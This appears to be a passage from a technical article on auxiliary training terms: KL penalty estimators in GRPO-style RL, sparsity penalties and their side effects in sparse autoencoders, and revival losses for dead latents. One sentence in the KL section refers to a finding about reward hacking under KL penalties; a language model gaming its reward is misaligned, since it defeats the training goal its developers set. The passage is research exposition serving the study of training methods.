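K3 in the loss pulls the policy back, but its gradient of 0.300 is that of the forward KL divergence, which puts the reference policy first. Tang and Munos (2025) prove this for any single choice in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL*, though they call this order reverse KL. The two penalties have the same minimum when there is no reward, but adding a reward leads to different best policies. On the earlier question, where the reference policy gives 68% of its probability to wrong answers,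 the best policy with $\beta = 0.2$ gives them 1.4% under reverse KL and 12.7% under forward KL.

Tang and Munos add that this pull is an accidental result of variance reduction. The $\rho - 1$ term in K3 is there to reduce noise in the estimate, and multiplying it by any number $\lambda$ leaves the estimate's average unchanged. But in the loss, the pull comes entirely from this term, so it grows in proportion to $\lambda$. An engineer who adjusted $\lambda$ to reduce the noise would also change the strength of the penalty.

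### Long answers and older samples

An early token can lead into a passage where the two policies differ greatly. A loss that estimates the divergence separately for each token leaves out that token's effect on the divergence at later tokens, so Tang and Munos call its gradient partial at best. The full gradient weights each token's update by the log-ratios of that token and all later tokens. Putting K1 in the reward can provide this weighting. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking KL Regularization in RLHF*, prove that K2 in the loss has the same average gradient as K1 in the reward, but their proof treats the whole answer as a single choice.

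Training also commonly uses one batch of answers for several updates, so most updates use answers from a slightly older policy. *On the Design of KL-Regularized Policy Gradient Algorithms for LLM Reasoning* (2025) shows that each token's KL estimate must then be multiplied by the current policy's probability divided by the older policy's. GRPO leaves this weight out. Without it, K1 in the loss can do active harm, because it trains the policy to make the older policy's answers less likely.

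DeepSeek added this weight to K3 in *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) and reported that it removes the gradient's bias and helps training converge stably. The weight helps even with fresh samples because, although it then equals 1, its gradient isn't zero, so differentiating the weighted estimate adds the missing part. In the one-token example, that part is −0.078, and adding it to 0.300 gives the correct 0.222.

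### What happened in training runs

In *A Comedy of Estimators*, Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025) tested K1 and K3 in both places. They trained two open models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, on 7,500 MATH problems, using coefficients of 0.05, 0.1, 0.3 and 1. All the answers came from the current policy, so samples from earlier policies can't explain the differences.

| Configuration | Average gradient | Training |
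|---|---|---|
| K1 in the reward | Correct | Stable |
| K1 in the loss | Zero | Unstable at some coefficients |
| K3 in the loss | Forward KL, token by token | Stable |
| K3 in the reward | Wrong, and can point away from the reference | Partial or complete collapse at every coefficient |

With K1 in the loss, Llama was unstable at every coefficient tested except 0.1, and Qwen was stable at 0.05 but not at 1. K1's gradient averages to zero, so it should have changed nothing, and Shah and colleagues suspect that noise in the gradient caused the instability. But when Liu and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model with K1 in the loss, the run was nearly indistinguishable from one with no penalty.

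K1 in the reward produced more accurate models than K3 in the loss, the other stable configuration. With a coefficient of 0.05, Qwen's relative gain in accuracy was 6% on two sets of mathematics problems and 19% on college physics, chemistry and biology questions, which were outside the training subject. Llama gained more on mathematics (16%) than on science (4%).

Shah and colleagues also tested Qwen with K3 in both the reward and the loss, which restores the correct gradient. This configuration, too, beat K3 in the loss alone, and it did best of all the configurations on the science questions. The fault therefore seems to lie in the missing part of the gradient rather than in K3 itself.

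One weakness is that equal coefficients don't guarantee equally strong penalties. Larger coefficients lowered accuracy in both stable configurations, so K3 in the loss may have done worse partly because it restrained the policy more. Shah and colleagues did find higher entropy and lower forward KL with K3 in the loss, but say this doesn't directly explain the accuracy gap. In Liu and colleagues' small model, by contrast, the policy drifted further and ended with less entropy with K3 in the loss than with K2.

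Tang and Munos avoided this problem by comparing runs at the same KL divergence. When they trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on MATH, runs with K3 in the loss earned about the same reward at each level of divergence as runs with a correct gradient. They suggest this happened because the policy stayed so close to the reference that forward and reverse KL were nearly equal.

The choice mattered much more when the two policies started far apart. Tang and Munos trained an 8-billion-parameter model to imitate a 70-billion-parameter one by minimizing the KL divergence between the two on the smaller model's own answers. A correct gradient for each token steadily reduced the divergence, while using K3 in the loss made little progress. Gradients that also counted each token's effect on later tokens reduced it even faster.

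K3 in the loss isn't always stable either. *Principled RL for Diffusion LLMs Emerges from a Sequence-Level Perspective* (2025) tested the estimators on diffusion language models, which refine many tokens at once instead of generating them from left to right. K3 in the loss caused severe gradient spikes, while K2 remained stable. With K1, the estimated KL divergence fell sharply below zero and the policy drifted unchecked.

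Liu and colleagues' analysis suggests a reason for the spikes. In the loss, K3 multiplies the update for a sampled token by $1-\rho$, where $\rho$ is the reference policy's probability for the token divided by the policy's. The correct multiplier is $-\log\rho$. If the reference policy gives a token 500 times the policy's probability, K3 multiplies the update by −499 instead of −6.2. K3's multiplier also never exceeds 1, so the penalty is too weak when the policy gives a token far more probability than the reference policy does.

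Some code hides this problem by changing the penalty again. The source code of verl, a training library, caps K3 at 10. K3 reaches the cap when the reference policy gives a token about 14 times the probability that the policy gives it. A capped value has no gradient, so the penalty in the loss then stops acting on that token. Shah and colleagues used verl for their runs on fresh answers, so the cap may be one reason that K3 in the loss was stable there.

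They also tested asynchronous training, in which one set of machines keeps generating answers while another updates the policy. This saves time, but the answers come from an older policy, so none of the four configurations has an unbiased gradient. They trained Qwen3-4B on Countdown at three levels of asynchrony, with a KL coefficient of 0.005. Training was unstable with no penalty, with K1 in the loss, or with K3 in the reward. It was stable with either K1 in the reward or K3 in the loss. Qwen2.5-7B showed the same pattern on MATH, where K1 in the reward again gave better final results than K3 in the loss.

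A penalty with the wrong gradient can still fix the failure that engineers added it to address. Even a correctly implemented penalty can be unnecessary. When Shah and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B to predict the inputs or outputs of short programs, using fresh answers, the run with no KL penalty did best.

### Changes in training libraries

The verl library has an option called K3+, which reports the value of K3 but trains on the gradient of K2. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) recommends the same combination because its value is unbiased and its gradient for each token is unbiased on fresh samples. For a long time, any run that used the option crashed on the first step that computed the penalty. MaxwellJryao (2026), a contributor, fixed the bug in April 2026.

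In TRL, Hugging Face's training library, GRPO still uses K3 in the loss, but the coefficient now defaults to zero. The *GRPO Trainer* documentation cites several studies in which GRPO worked without the penalty. In TRL's *Paper Index*, the recipes for DAPO, Dr. GRPO and GSPO set the coefficient to zero, while the recipe for DeepSeek-R1 sets it to 0.001. The index also describes a setting that reproduces DeepSeek's weighted K3. Another library, Prime-RL, seems to have removed the KL term from its loss, according to Shah and colleagues.

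Verma argues in *What Broke & Why* that nearly every GRPO implementation gets the gradient wrong, and recommends putting K1 in the reward until libraries adopt the weighted K3. That is sensible when the aim is a reverse KL penalty, but not everyone may want one. Forward KL is more sensitive to answers that the policy has dropped, so an engineer could reasonably choose K3 in the loss if they know what it optimizes.

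### Correct readings from the wrong penalty

In the one-token example, K1 and K3 both give an average divergence of 0.193, wherever they appear in the code. An engineer who watches only that number can't tell whether the penalty is restraining the policy, doing nothing or pushing it away from the reference policy. A rising KL curve could mean that $\beta$ is too small, but with K3 in the reward, raising $\beta$ could make the drift worse.

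The logged KL divergence can also be wrong. PyTorch's documentation for its K3 function warns that the estimate is unbiased only when the tokens were sampled from the policy whose probabilities the code passes in. If they came from another source, such as an older policy, the average is still positive and looks plausible, but it estimates neither the forward nor the reverse KL divergence. TRL doesn't log KL divergence at all when the penalty's coefficient is zero.

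Experiments on "the KL penalty" may therefore have tested different objectives. Early RLHF systems typically put K1 in the reward, whereas GRPO put K3 in the loss, so two studies may have conflicting results because one penalized reverse KL and the other forward KL. The earlier finding that reward hacking was similar at every KL coefficient could mean either that a working penalty doesn't help or that the penalty was K1 in the loss, which would be expected to produce much the same result. Readers need to know the estimator and its placement to interpret such a finding, and Verma recommends recording both with every run.

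An engineer can check the code directly by giving it a vocabulary of two or three tokens, where the exact gradient is easy to calculate, and comparing the two averages. MaxwellJryao's fix included a simpler automatic test, which confirms that K3+ produces the gradient of K2. Neither check covers the effect of one token on later ones, so for long answers an engineer would also need to test short sequences.

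## Sparsity penalties and the features they create

Unlike entropy bonuses and KL penalties, which act on a model's outputs, the sparsity penalty in a sparse autoencoder (SAE) acts on an internal code that researchers read to learn what a language model represents. Its side effects can therefore lead researchers to false beliefs about the language model.

Researchers add the penalty because of a widely held view that a language model represents each concept as a direction, and that its activation at a word is the sum of the directions for the concepts present. In *Sparse but Wrong*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) suggest "country", "North America", "starts with C" and "noun" as concepts present at the word "Canada". They use "feature" for a concept that the model represents and "latent" for the SAE unit meant to capture one.

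A model can represent more features than it has dimensions, so there are many ways to write an activation as a sum of dictionary directions, and reconstruction alone doesn't identify the right one. If only a few features are present at a time, a sparsity penalty should help, because it favours sums of few directions. But such a sum can still be wrong, and *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) points out that only the reconstruction term of the training objective is directly tied to the language model's behaviour.

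### L1, TopK and learned thresholds

The L1 penalty charges for the size of each latent. Suppose an input contains a latent's direction at strength $a$, and the SAE gives that latent the value $z \ge 0$. The loss is

$$(a-z)^2 + \lambda z$$

Its derivative, $-2(a-z)+\lambda$, is zero at

$$z = a - \frac{\lambda}{2}$$

Every active latent therefore comes out too small by $\lambda/2$, an effect known as shrinkage. With $\lambda = 1$, a strength of 3.0 becomes 2.5 and 1.2 becomes 0.7. A strength of 0.4 becomes zero, because $z$ can't be negative. The penalty is meant to remove the weakest latent, but shrinking the other two is a side effect.

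An SAE could halve its sparsity penalty without changing the reconstruction by doubling the length of every decoder direction and halving every latent. Repeating this would remove almost all of the penalty. Engineers usually prevent this by fixing every direction at length one. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (Dorrell, 2026) shows that a common alternative, multiplying each latent's penalty by the length of its direction, has the same solutions as fixing the lengths, up to scaling.

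TopK keeps the $k$ largest latents at full size, so it avoids shrinkage, but it uses $k$ latents on every input, whether the input is simple or complicated. BatchTopK keeps the largest values across a whole batch, so the number of latents can vary between inputs and only averages $k$. JumpReLU learns a threshold for each latent and sets values below it to zero, leaving values above it unchanged. Its penalty typically depends on how many latents are active, not on how large they are.

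| Method | Strengths 3.0, 1.2, 0.4 become | Strengths 3.0, 0.4, 0.3 become |
|---|---|---|
| L1 with λ = 1 | 2.5, 0.7, 0 | 2.5, 0, 0 |
| TopK with k = 2 | 3.0, 1.2, 0 | 3.0, 0.4, 0 |
| Learned threshold of 0.5 | 3.0, 1.2, 0 | 3.0, 0, 0 |

### Absorption

Replacing L1 fixes shrinkage, but sparsity itself causes a more serious distortion. Suppose a model represents "starts with S" and "the word *short*" as two perpendicular directions of length one. The second feature is a child of the first, because it occurs only when the first does. On the word "short", the activation is the sum of both directions. An SAE with one latent for each feature sets both latents to 1, which gives an L1 penalty of 2.

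Suppose instead that the child latent points along the sum of the parent and child directions. The sum has length $\sqrt{2}$, so a latent with a unit-length direction needs a value of about 1.41, and the parent latent can stay off. The reconstruction is equally good, and the L1 penalty falls from 2 to 1.41. The parent latent still fires on other words that start with S, so it looks like a "starts with S" latent but has an exception for "short". Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) named this effect "feature absorption" in *A is for Absorption*.

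Training can reach this solution gradually. If the child's direction takes over a fraction $\delta$ of the parent's, the parent latent has to supply only the remaining $1-\delta$, and the total cost is

$$(1-\delta) + \sqrt{1+\delta^2}$$

This falls steadily from 2 with no absorption to 1.62 at $\delta = 0.5$ and 1.41 at $\delta = 1$, so every small step towards absorption lowers the loss. In the 2024 paper's proof, the child's direction can grow longer than one, so the penalty falls from 2 to 1. TopK has no L1 penalty to reduce, but coding "short" with one latent frees a place for another, and Chanin and colleagues found absorption in TopK SAEs too.

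The first demonstration of absorption used artificial data with four perpendicular features and an SAE with four latents. When the features occurred independently, the SAE recovered all of them. When one feature (the child) occurred only together with another (the parent), the parent's latent stopped firing whenever the child was present, and the direction of the child's latent became the sum of the two features' directions. The SAE still learned the other two features perfectly. A weaker form of absorption appeared even when the child occurred without its parent 5% of the time.

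The researchers then looked for absorption in Gemma-2-2B, an open Google model, using SAEs that Google DeepMind had released. They prompted the model for the first letters of words and trained a probe, a simple classifier, to read the letter directly from the model's activations. One latent seemed to represent "starts with S" and fired on most such words, but not on "short", even though the probe classified that word correctly and the model could spell it. A latent specific to "short" fired instead. Its direction was only about a fifth as aligned with the probe's "starts with S" direction as the main latent's was, but it fired about five times as strongly, so it contributed a similar amount of that feature.

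Removing the "short" latent affected the model's answer far more than removing any other latent. After the researchers removed the latent's component along the probe's direction, removing the rest had no significant effect, so the model was relying on that absorbed component to name the letter.

They counted a case as absorption only if all the main latents for a letter were silent and one other latent had a clearly dominant effect. Even with this strict test, they found absorption in every SAE they examined, including hundreds of public ones. It was more common in wider and sparser SAEs. Absorption matters for anyone who wants to use a latent to detect, say, deception, because people usually interpret a latent by looking at examples where it fires, and these can't show the cases it misses.

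Later work found that absorption could be severe. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues, 2025) reports an absorption rate of 0.49 for first letters in a BatchTopK SAE with 65,536 latents and an L0 of 40. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) extends the test from first letters to families of concepts.

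Dorrell proved a more general result for SAEs trained with L1. At an optimum, no latent is active only while a second latent is active, unless the two point in the same direction. In an SAE trained on GPT-2's activations, this held for all of about 14 million pairs of latents on text like the training data. It failed for some pairs on French and German Wikipedia and on code. So if an SAE has no "labrador" latent nested under a "dog" latent, that isn't evidence that the language model lacks the hierarchy.

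The same reduction in the L1 penalty explains why wider SAEs split concepts more finely. If an input activates two latents, representing it with a single latent in its direction would lower the penalty. Dorrell shows that with enough latents, one optimal dictionary has a separate latent for every input.

A strong penalty can also have the opposite effect and merge specific concepts into a general one. Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *HiPACE*, call this absorption as well, so their figures aren't comparable with the first-letter rates. In their model, each child, such as "apple" or "pear", is a shared "fruit" direction plus a perpendicular direction of its own with length $\alpha$. Suppose $k$ children are present and each active latent costs $\lambda$. Coding every child costs $\lambda k$ with no error, while using a single "fruit" latent costs $\lambda$ and leaves a squared error of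 $\alpha^2 k$. The single latent is cheaper when

$$\lambda > \frac{\alpha^2 k}{k-1}$$

If $\alpha^2 = 0.5$, the threshold is 1 with two children present and 0.625 with five. TopK SAEs trained on artificial data switched close to the predicted point in 12 of 16 settings. In a language model, the SAE directions for families of words followed the predicted ordering, including for families that Zhang and colleagues had held out. But they developed the measure used for this test after finding that their preregistered measure mostly reflected family size, so the result is less direct evidence for the formula.

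### Hedging

Absorption gets worse with width, but *Feature Hedging* (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) showed that narrow SAEs have a different problem, called feature hedging, which comes from the primary objective. When an SAE has too few latents, the reconstruction error pushes each latent to mix in parts of correlated features that have no latent of their own.

The simplest case is an SAE with a single latent and no sparsity penalty. Suppose, using one set of probabilities from the paper, that a parent feature occurs alone in 30% of inputs and together with its child in another 10%, while the rest contain neither. Ideally, the latent would point exactly along the parent, reconstructing the first group perfectly and leaving a squared error of 1 on the second, for an average of 0.10 across all inputs. If the latent tilts about 17 degrees towards the child, the error rises to 0.08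 on the first group but falls to 0.45 on the second. The average drops to 0.07, so minimizing reconstruction error favors the mixed latent.

Any correlation between two features can cause hedging, even if neither depends on the other. If the correlation is negative, the latent picks up a negative amount of the missing feature. In these small models, a stronger L1 penalty didn't help with parent and child features or with negatively correlated ones. It did reduce hedging when two features merely tended to occur together, because a mixed latent fires on more inputs and so incurs a larger penalty. In that case, the auxiliary term counteracted a flaw in the primary objective.

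The researchers measured hedging in Gemma-2-2B by adding 64 latents to trained SAEs and continuing training. If the old latents had been mixing in features that the new ones could now represent, the old latents should shift along the new latents' directions. This happened most in the narrowest SAEs, but the researchers still detected hedging in SAEs with 65,536 latents. In one case, they added a single latent, which came to represent links to style sheets in web pages. The old latent that changed most represented "rel", an HTML attribute mainly used in such links.

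| | Absorption | Hedging |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the pressure | Sparsity | Reconstruction error when latents are scarce |
| Relation between the features | One occurs only with the other | Any correlation |
| What happens to the latent | It stays silent where it should fire | It contains part of another feature |
| In a wider SAE | Worse | Better |

### The wrong number of active latents

An SAE can have enough latents overall but be allowed too few on each input. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso studied this with 50 artificial features, about 11 of which were present at a time on average. They trained SAEs with three settings of L0:

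| L0 | What the SAE learned |
|---|---|
| 5 | Every latent was affected by mixing, especially those for common features |
| 11 | The true features |
| 18 | Many correct latents, but others that mixed features |

They then built an SAE from the true features and limited it to an L0 of 5. Its mean squared error was 4.88, compared with 2.73 for the trained SAE with the wrong features. When an SAE can't activate a latent for every feature present, adding parts of the missing features to the active latents reduces the error. The researchers consider this a form of hedging. They also proved that when L0 is too low, the correct dictionary isn't a local minimum, so training moves away from it. In a smaller experiment with a true L0 of 2, they started an SAE at the correct solution and set L0 to 1.8, and training still produced mixed latents.

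Because of this mixing, a latent for French poetry may include a negative amount of "Harry Potter" if the two rarely appear together. Amplifying that latent to steer a language model then also pushes the model away from Harry Potter. An L0 that is too low early in training can also cause errors that persist after it is corrected. SAEs whose L0 started at 20 and fell to 11 learned the correct features, while those whose L0 started at 2 and rose to 11 kept many incorrect ones.

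These results undermine a standard way of comparing SAEs, in which researchers plot reconstruction error against L0 and prefer the design with the lower error at each L0. Below the true L0, a perfect SAE would have a higher error than one that had learned the wrong features. So the evidence that TopK reconstructs better than L1 at equal sparsity shows that TopK is better at the training objective, but not that its features are closer to the language model's.

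Nobody knows the true L0 for a real language model, so Chanin and Garriga-Alonso looked for indirect signs. Mixing makes the latents' directions more similar, and in the artificial data their average similarity was lowest at the true L0. In SAEs for Gemma-2-2B and a small Llama model, similarity rose sharply once L0 fell below about 200. Simple classifiers built on the latents also worked best near that L0. Many public SAEs have an L0 below 100. For one of Google's newer models, its *gemma scope 2 4b it* page generally recommends 30 to 60, though the best L0 for that model may be different.

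The case for an L0 of 200 isn't settled. In the first-letter experiments on Gemma-2-2B, the cleanest latents appeared at an L0 of about 25 to 50 in the earlier layers and 50 to 100 in the later ones. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suspect that a single L0 can be too low for some latents and too high for others. The best L0 may also depend on the position in the text, since Lubana and colleagues found that activations grow more complex as a text goes on. Learned thresholds may make the choice less critical. On artificial data, JumpReLU SAEs reached an L0 close to the true 11 across a wide range of penalty coefficients.

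### Dense latents

Many SAEs contain dense latents, which fire on more than 10% of tokens and seem out of place in a code that is supposed to be sparse. In *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025) tested whether SAE training creates them. They took the directions used by the dense latents in an SAE for Gemma 2 2B, removed everything along those directions from the model's activations, and trained a new SAE on what remained. The new SAE learned almost no dense latents. When they instead removed the directions of an equal number of ordinary latents, dense latents appeared again. This suggests that dense latents reflect something in the language model's activations.

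Some dense latents had recognizable functions. A few tracked position in a sentence or paragraph, which is relevant at every word. Others raised or lowered the probability that the next word would start with a particular letter. One pair correlated strongly with the entropy of the model's next-word predictions, and removing it made the predictions more certain.

Other pairs appeared to track whichever topics were active in a particular text. The two latents of one pair seemed to represent facts about a casino and the search for a buyer in one text, and healthcare and a press conference in another. Sun and colleagues steered the model towards one latent or the other and asked an automated judge which one the resulting text matched. For the most responsive pairs, the judge was unsure in 2–5% of cases when the examples it was given came from the same text, but in 53–80% when they came from other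 texts. A researcher who expected each latent to have one fixed meaning could easily dismiss such a pair as noise.

Sun and colleagues explained fewer than half of the dense latents, and they suspect that some are noisy mixtures of sparse features. Their removal experiment also can't show that each latent matches a unit that the language model uses. Dense latents tend to come in pairs with nearly opposite directions, and Dorrell shows that this follows from the SAE's objective. Latents usually can't be negative, so when a quantity varies in both directions on most inputs, the objective favors using one latent for each direction. The pairs disappear in SAEs that allow negative values. So the SAE probably splits a signal from the language model into two latents.

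Some engineers now add another auxiliary term to get rid of dense latents. According to *Announcing Gemma Scope 2*, Google DeepMind's newer SAEs penalize how often latents fire, which prevented high-frequency latents from forming. If the dense signals are real, they remain in the language model despite the penalty, and the SAE has to leave them out of its reconstruction or spread them over less frequent latents, where they would be harder to recognize.

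### Nested dictionaries

One repair for absorption is a Matryoshka SAE, named after Russian nesting dolls. Its latents have a fixed order, and the loss includes a separate reconstruction error for each of several nested dictionaries:

$$L = \sum_{m\in M}\|x-\hat{x}_m\|_2^2$$

Here $\hat{x}_m$ is the reconstruction from the first $m$ latents alone. Bussmann and colleagues used five sizes, from 2,048 to 65,536, and also included a revival loss. Suppose the "starts with S" latent is in the smallest dictionary and the "short" latent is only in a larger one. The smallest dictionary has to reconstruct the word "short" without the specific latent. If the general latent did not activate, that reconstruction would get worse, so absorption now increases the reconstruction loss.

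They first compared the designs on artificial data, where the parent latent stopped firing alongside its children in the ordinary SAE but not in the Matryoshka SAE. They then turned to a small model trained on children's stories. As ordinary SAEs grew from 300 to 1,000 latents, a latent for female words stopped firing on "Lily", which had acquired a latent of its own. A Matryoshka SAE with 25,000 latents had specific latents for names but kept a general one without such gaps. On Gemma-2-2B, the results at an L0 of 40 were:

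| | BatchTopK | Matryoshka |
|---|---|---|
| Absorption rate | 0.49 | 0.05 |
| Latents needed per first letter | 3 | 1 |
| Variance explained | 72% | 70% |

The Matryoshka SAE also took about 50% longer to train. Its slightly worse reconstruction is expected, since absorption is one way to reconstruct well with few latents. Sparser SAEs tend to absorb more, so the gap in absorption may be unusually large at this L0, which is well below the 200 that Chanin and Garriga-Alonso favour for the same layer. Google DeepMind (2025) nevertheless adopted the technique for its newer SAEs. General concepts probably benefit most, and the LessWrong post *a bunch of matryoshka saes* gives parts of speech as an example.

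The extra reconstruction errors, which are auxiliary terms added to repair a side effect of sparsity, also have a less visible side effect called hedging. The smallest dictionary is in effect a narrow SAE, so its latents mix in features that only the larger dictionaries can represent separately.

In their hedging study, Chanin and colleagues tried to balance absorption against hedging by giving each dictionary's error its own weight. Absorption subtracts child features from what activates a parent latent, while hedging adds them, so the right weight might make the two cancel. In a small model with one parent and three children, a weight of 0.25 on the inner dictionary gave nearly perfect features. For Gemma-2-2B, they gave each dictionary's error about 0.75 times the weight of the next larger one's. This beat both ordinary and standard Matryoshka SAEs on several tests while keeping absorption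 low. Higher weights for the smaller dictionaries gave better results on one test, which measured how well the latents isolated misleading correlations, and the researchers couldn't fully explain why. They also found cases where no single weight could cancel both effects for every latent, and suggested learning a separate weight for each latent.

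## Revival losses for units that never activate

No sparsity penalty, however well designed, does anything for a latent that never activates. For each input $x$, an SAE's encoder gives every latent a score, the pre-activation:

$$a_i = w_i\cdot(x-b) + c_i$$

Here $w_i$ holds the latent's encoder weights, $c_i$ is its bias, and $b$ is a bias that all latents share. The ReLU function sets negative scores to zero, and a TopK SAE also zeroes every score outside the $k$ largest. The decoder multiplies each remaining value $z_i$ by the latent's direction $d_i$ and adds up the results.

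The gradient for $d_i$ is proportional to $z_i$, so it is zero whenever the latent is off. The encoder weights get no gradient either, because a small change in the score, such as from −3 to −2.9, leaves $z_i$ at zero. A latent that is off on every input therefore keeps its weights and can revive only if other parameters change. Some dead latents never score above zero, while others do but never make the top $k$.

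### Resampling, ghost gradients and AuxK

Resampling is the oldest of the three common repairs for SAEs. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues used it in *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023). At a few fixed points in training, they looked for dead latents, which had not fired for thousands of steps. They ran the SAE on a large sample of inputs and randomly drew one for each dead latent, favouring inputs the SAE reconstructed worst. That input became the latent's new decoder direction, and a scaled-down copy became its new encoder weights. Resampling edits parameters directly and doesn't change the loss, so it isn't an auxiliary objective.

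The January 2024 issue of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* introduced ghost gradients, which add a loss. The code runs the SAE a second time using only the dead latents, with an exponential in place of ReLU. An exponential is positive for any score, so every dead latent gets some gradient. The code scales the output to half the length of the main reconstruction's error, measures how poorly it matches that error, and rescales the resulting loss to the size of the reconstruction loss.

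The third method, AuxK, is the revival loss that Gao and colleagues used for their SAE with 16 million latents. It also asks dead latents to reconstruct what the live ones missed, but it keeps the ReLU. Let $D$ be a fixed number of dead latents with the highest scores on the current input. Then

$$e = x-\hat{x}, \qquad \hat{e} = \sum_{i\in D}\text{ReLU}(a_i)\,d_i, \qquad L_{\text{aux}} = \|e-\hat{e}\|_2^2$$

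and the total loss is

$$L = \|x-\hat{x}\|_2^2 + \tfrac{1}{32}L_{\text{aux}}$$

Suppose a dead latent is the only one in $D$, and the error $e$ has a component of 0.8 along its direction. If the latent's score is 0.3, the part of the auxiliary loss that it can affect is $(0.8-0.3)^2 = 0.25$. The derivative with respect to the score is −1, or about −0.03 after multiplying by 1/32, so training raises the score. If the score is −0.3, ReLU makes both the latent's output and the derivative zero. AuxK can therefore directly help an outranked latent, but not one whose score is always negative.

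The details vary between projects. *Aligning Sentence Embeddings to Human Concepts via Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) gives 0.1 as an example coefficient, about three times the usual value. *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026) adapts the loss to networks whose latents span several layers of a language model, and selects $D$ from the dead latents of all layers together. The definition of "dead" also varies. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* counts units as dead after 100 training steps without activity in its GPT-2 runs and after 1,000 in its Mistral runs.

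That paper also treats the error $e$ as a fixed target. Otherwise the gradient of the auxiliary loss would reach the live latents, and training could lower the loss by changing the error instead of reviving dead latents. Even with a fixed target, the auxiliary loss can still affect live latents. In the setup of *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (2026), its gradient also reaches the shared bias $b$, which enters every latent's score. The effect there was probably tiny, since at most 3 of 16,384 latents were dead at any recorded checkpoint.

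### The short career of ghost gradients

In February 2024, Anthropic disclosed a bug in its implementation of ghost gradients, a method it had proposed a month earlier. The code had marked every latent as dead at the start of training, so it applied ghost gradients to all of them. Removing the bug made the training loss worse, even with the ghost loss excluded from the comparison. At least part of the benefit therefore came from giving extra gradient to latents that didn't need reviving. The method had helped a lot on one-layer language models but made little difference on larger ones, and the team wrote that it didn't understand well why or when the method helped.

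Google DeepMind's interpretability team then tried to replicate the result and found that ghost gradients did worse than resampling. Multiplying the ghost loss by the proportion of dead latents made ghost gradients competitive. One likely reason this helped is that the original recipe scales the ghost loss to match the reconstruction loss however few latents are dead, so a handful of dead latents can affect training as much as thousands. The team saw no compelling reason to switch and kept resampling as its default.

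By April, Anthropic used neither resampling nor ghost gradients. Neither had lowered the loss, and fewer than 1% of its latents were dead at the end of training. The team had also changed the form of the sparsity penalty, which now rose from zero over the first 5% of training, among other things. It initialized the encoder as the transpose of the decoder, which Gao and colleagues also found important. But the problem returned at a larger scale. Gao and colleagues point out that only 12 million of the 34 million latents in a later Anthropic SAE were alive, so about 65% were dead.

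### Dead before the first step

All three repairs assume that latents die during training, and often they do. In its February note, Anthropic blamed the sparsity penalty for killing latents before they found a useful direction, and high learning rates can do the same. But Simon, Adams and Zou (2026), in *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders*, found that many latents are dead before training starts. They set out to explain why the same SAE configuration left almost no dead latents on GPT-2 but 72% on AlphaFold3, which predicts protein structures.

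They found that the cause is a large constant offset in the activations. Suppose one entry of the activation vector is always near 1,000, while the others vary around zero with a standard deviation of 1. A new latent with a weight of 0.01 on that entry starts from a score of +10 on every input, and one with a weight of −0.01 starts from −10. The other entries typically move the score by about 1, so the first latent always fires and the second never does.

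More generally, let $\mu$ be the mean activation vector and $\sigma$ the vector of standard deviations. Both biases are zero at the start, so a score splits into two parts:

$$a_i = w_i\cdot\mu + w_i\cdot(x-\mu)$$

The first part is the same for every input. Across latents with random weights of length one, it is roughly normal with standard deviation $\|\mu\|/\sqrt{d}$, where $d$ is the number of dimensions. The second part varies from input to input, with standard deviation $\|\sigma\|/\sqrt{d}$. Among 100,000 inputs, its largest value will be about 4.26 standard deviations. A latent is therefore always negative if its constant part lies below $-4.26\,\|\sigma\|/\sqrt{d}$. With $\gamma = \|\mu\|/\|\sigma\|$, the chance of this is

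$$P(\text{dead}) = \Phi\left(-\frac{4.26}{\gamma}\right)$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below $z$. The number of dimensions cancels out. A TopK SAE sets a higher bar, and when $\gamma$ is above about 3, a similar formula gives the share of latents that never get into the top $k$. With $k = 64$ and 8,192 latents, the formulas give:

| γ | Always negative | Never in the top 64 |
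|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001% | Formula unreliable |
| 4.26 | 16% | 92% |
| 15 | 39% | 98% |
| Very large | 50% | 99.2% |

The last column includes the always-negative latents. Their share can't exceed one half, because random weights are as likely to point towards the mean as away from it. In a TopK SAE with a very large offset, the same 64 latents activate on every input.

Simon and colleagues checked this on 454 layers from 19 models of language, images, proteins and genomes, without fitting the formulas to the data. The rank correlation between $\gamma$ and the initial death rate was 0.82 for always-negative latents and 0.89 for outranked ones. The formula for always-negative latents predicts too many deaths in some layers, where activations take extreme values more often than under a normal distribution. In one layer of the protein model ESM3, the varying part of the score typically reached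 8 standard deviations instead of the expected 4.26, which was enough to activate many latents that the formula counts as dead.

Before measuring $\gamma$, Simon and colleagues rescaled each token's activations to a common size. Without that step, the correlation within DINOv3-7B, a vision model, reversed to −0.61. The layers with the worst offsets also had the activation sizes that varied most across tokens, which inflated $\sigma$ and hid the offset.

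### Two ways back

Outranked latents revive quite quickly. The latents best aligned with the mean fire on every input at first, and their activations grow until together they reproduce the mean. Their activations then shrink, which lowers the threshold for the top $k$ and allows other latents to enter it. On artificial data with $\gamma = 20$, this process took about 200,000 steps.

Always-negative latents cannot revive until the shared bias $b$ learns the mean. When Simon and colleagues froze the bias, these latents never revived. A trainable bias still learns slowly, because the encoder weights multiply the large inputs and can therefore capture the mean with small changes, which leaves little error to move the bias. With $\gamma$ at 5 or below, the bias covered about 99% of the distance to the mean within 200,000 steps. After 2 million steps, it had covered about 90% with $\gamma$ at 20,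 but only 50–70% with $\gamma$ at 30 or more, where 75–90% of latents were still dead.

The size of the offset matters separately from $\gamma$. One layer of AlphaFold3 and one of ESM3 both had a $\gamma$ of about 15 and started with 98% dead latents, but AlphaFold3's mean vector was 160 times as long as ESM3's. After the same amount of training, 98% of latents were still dead for AlphaFold3, compared with 83% for ESM3.

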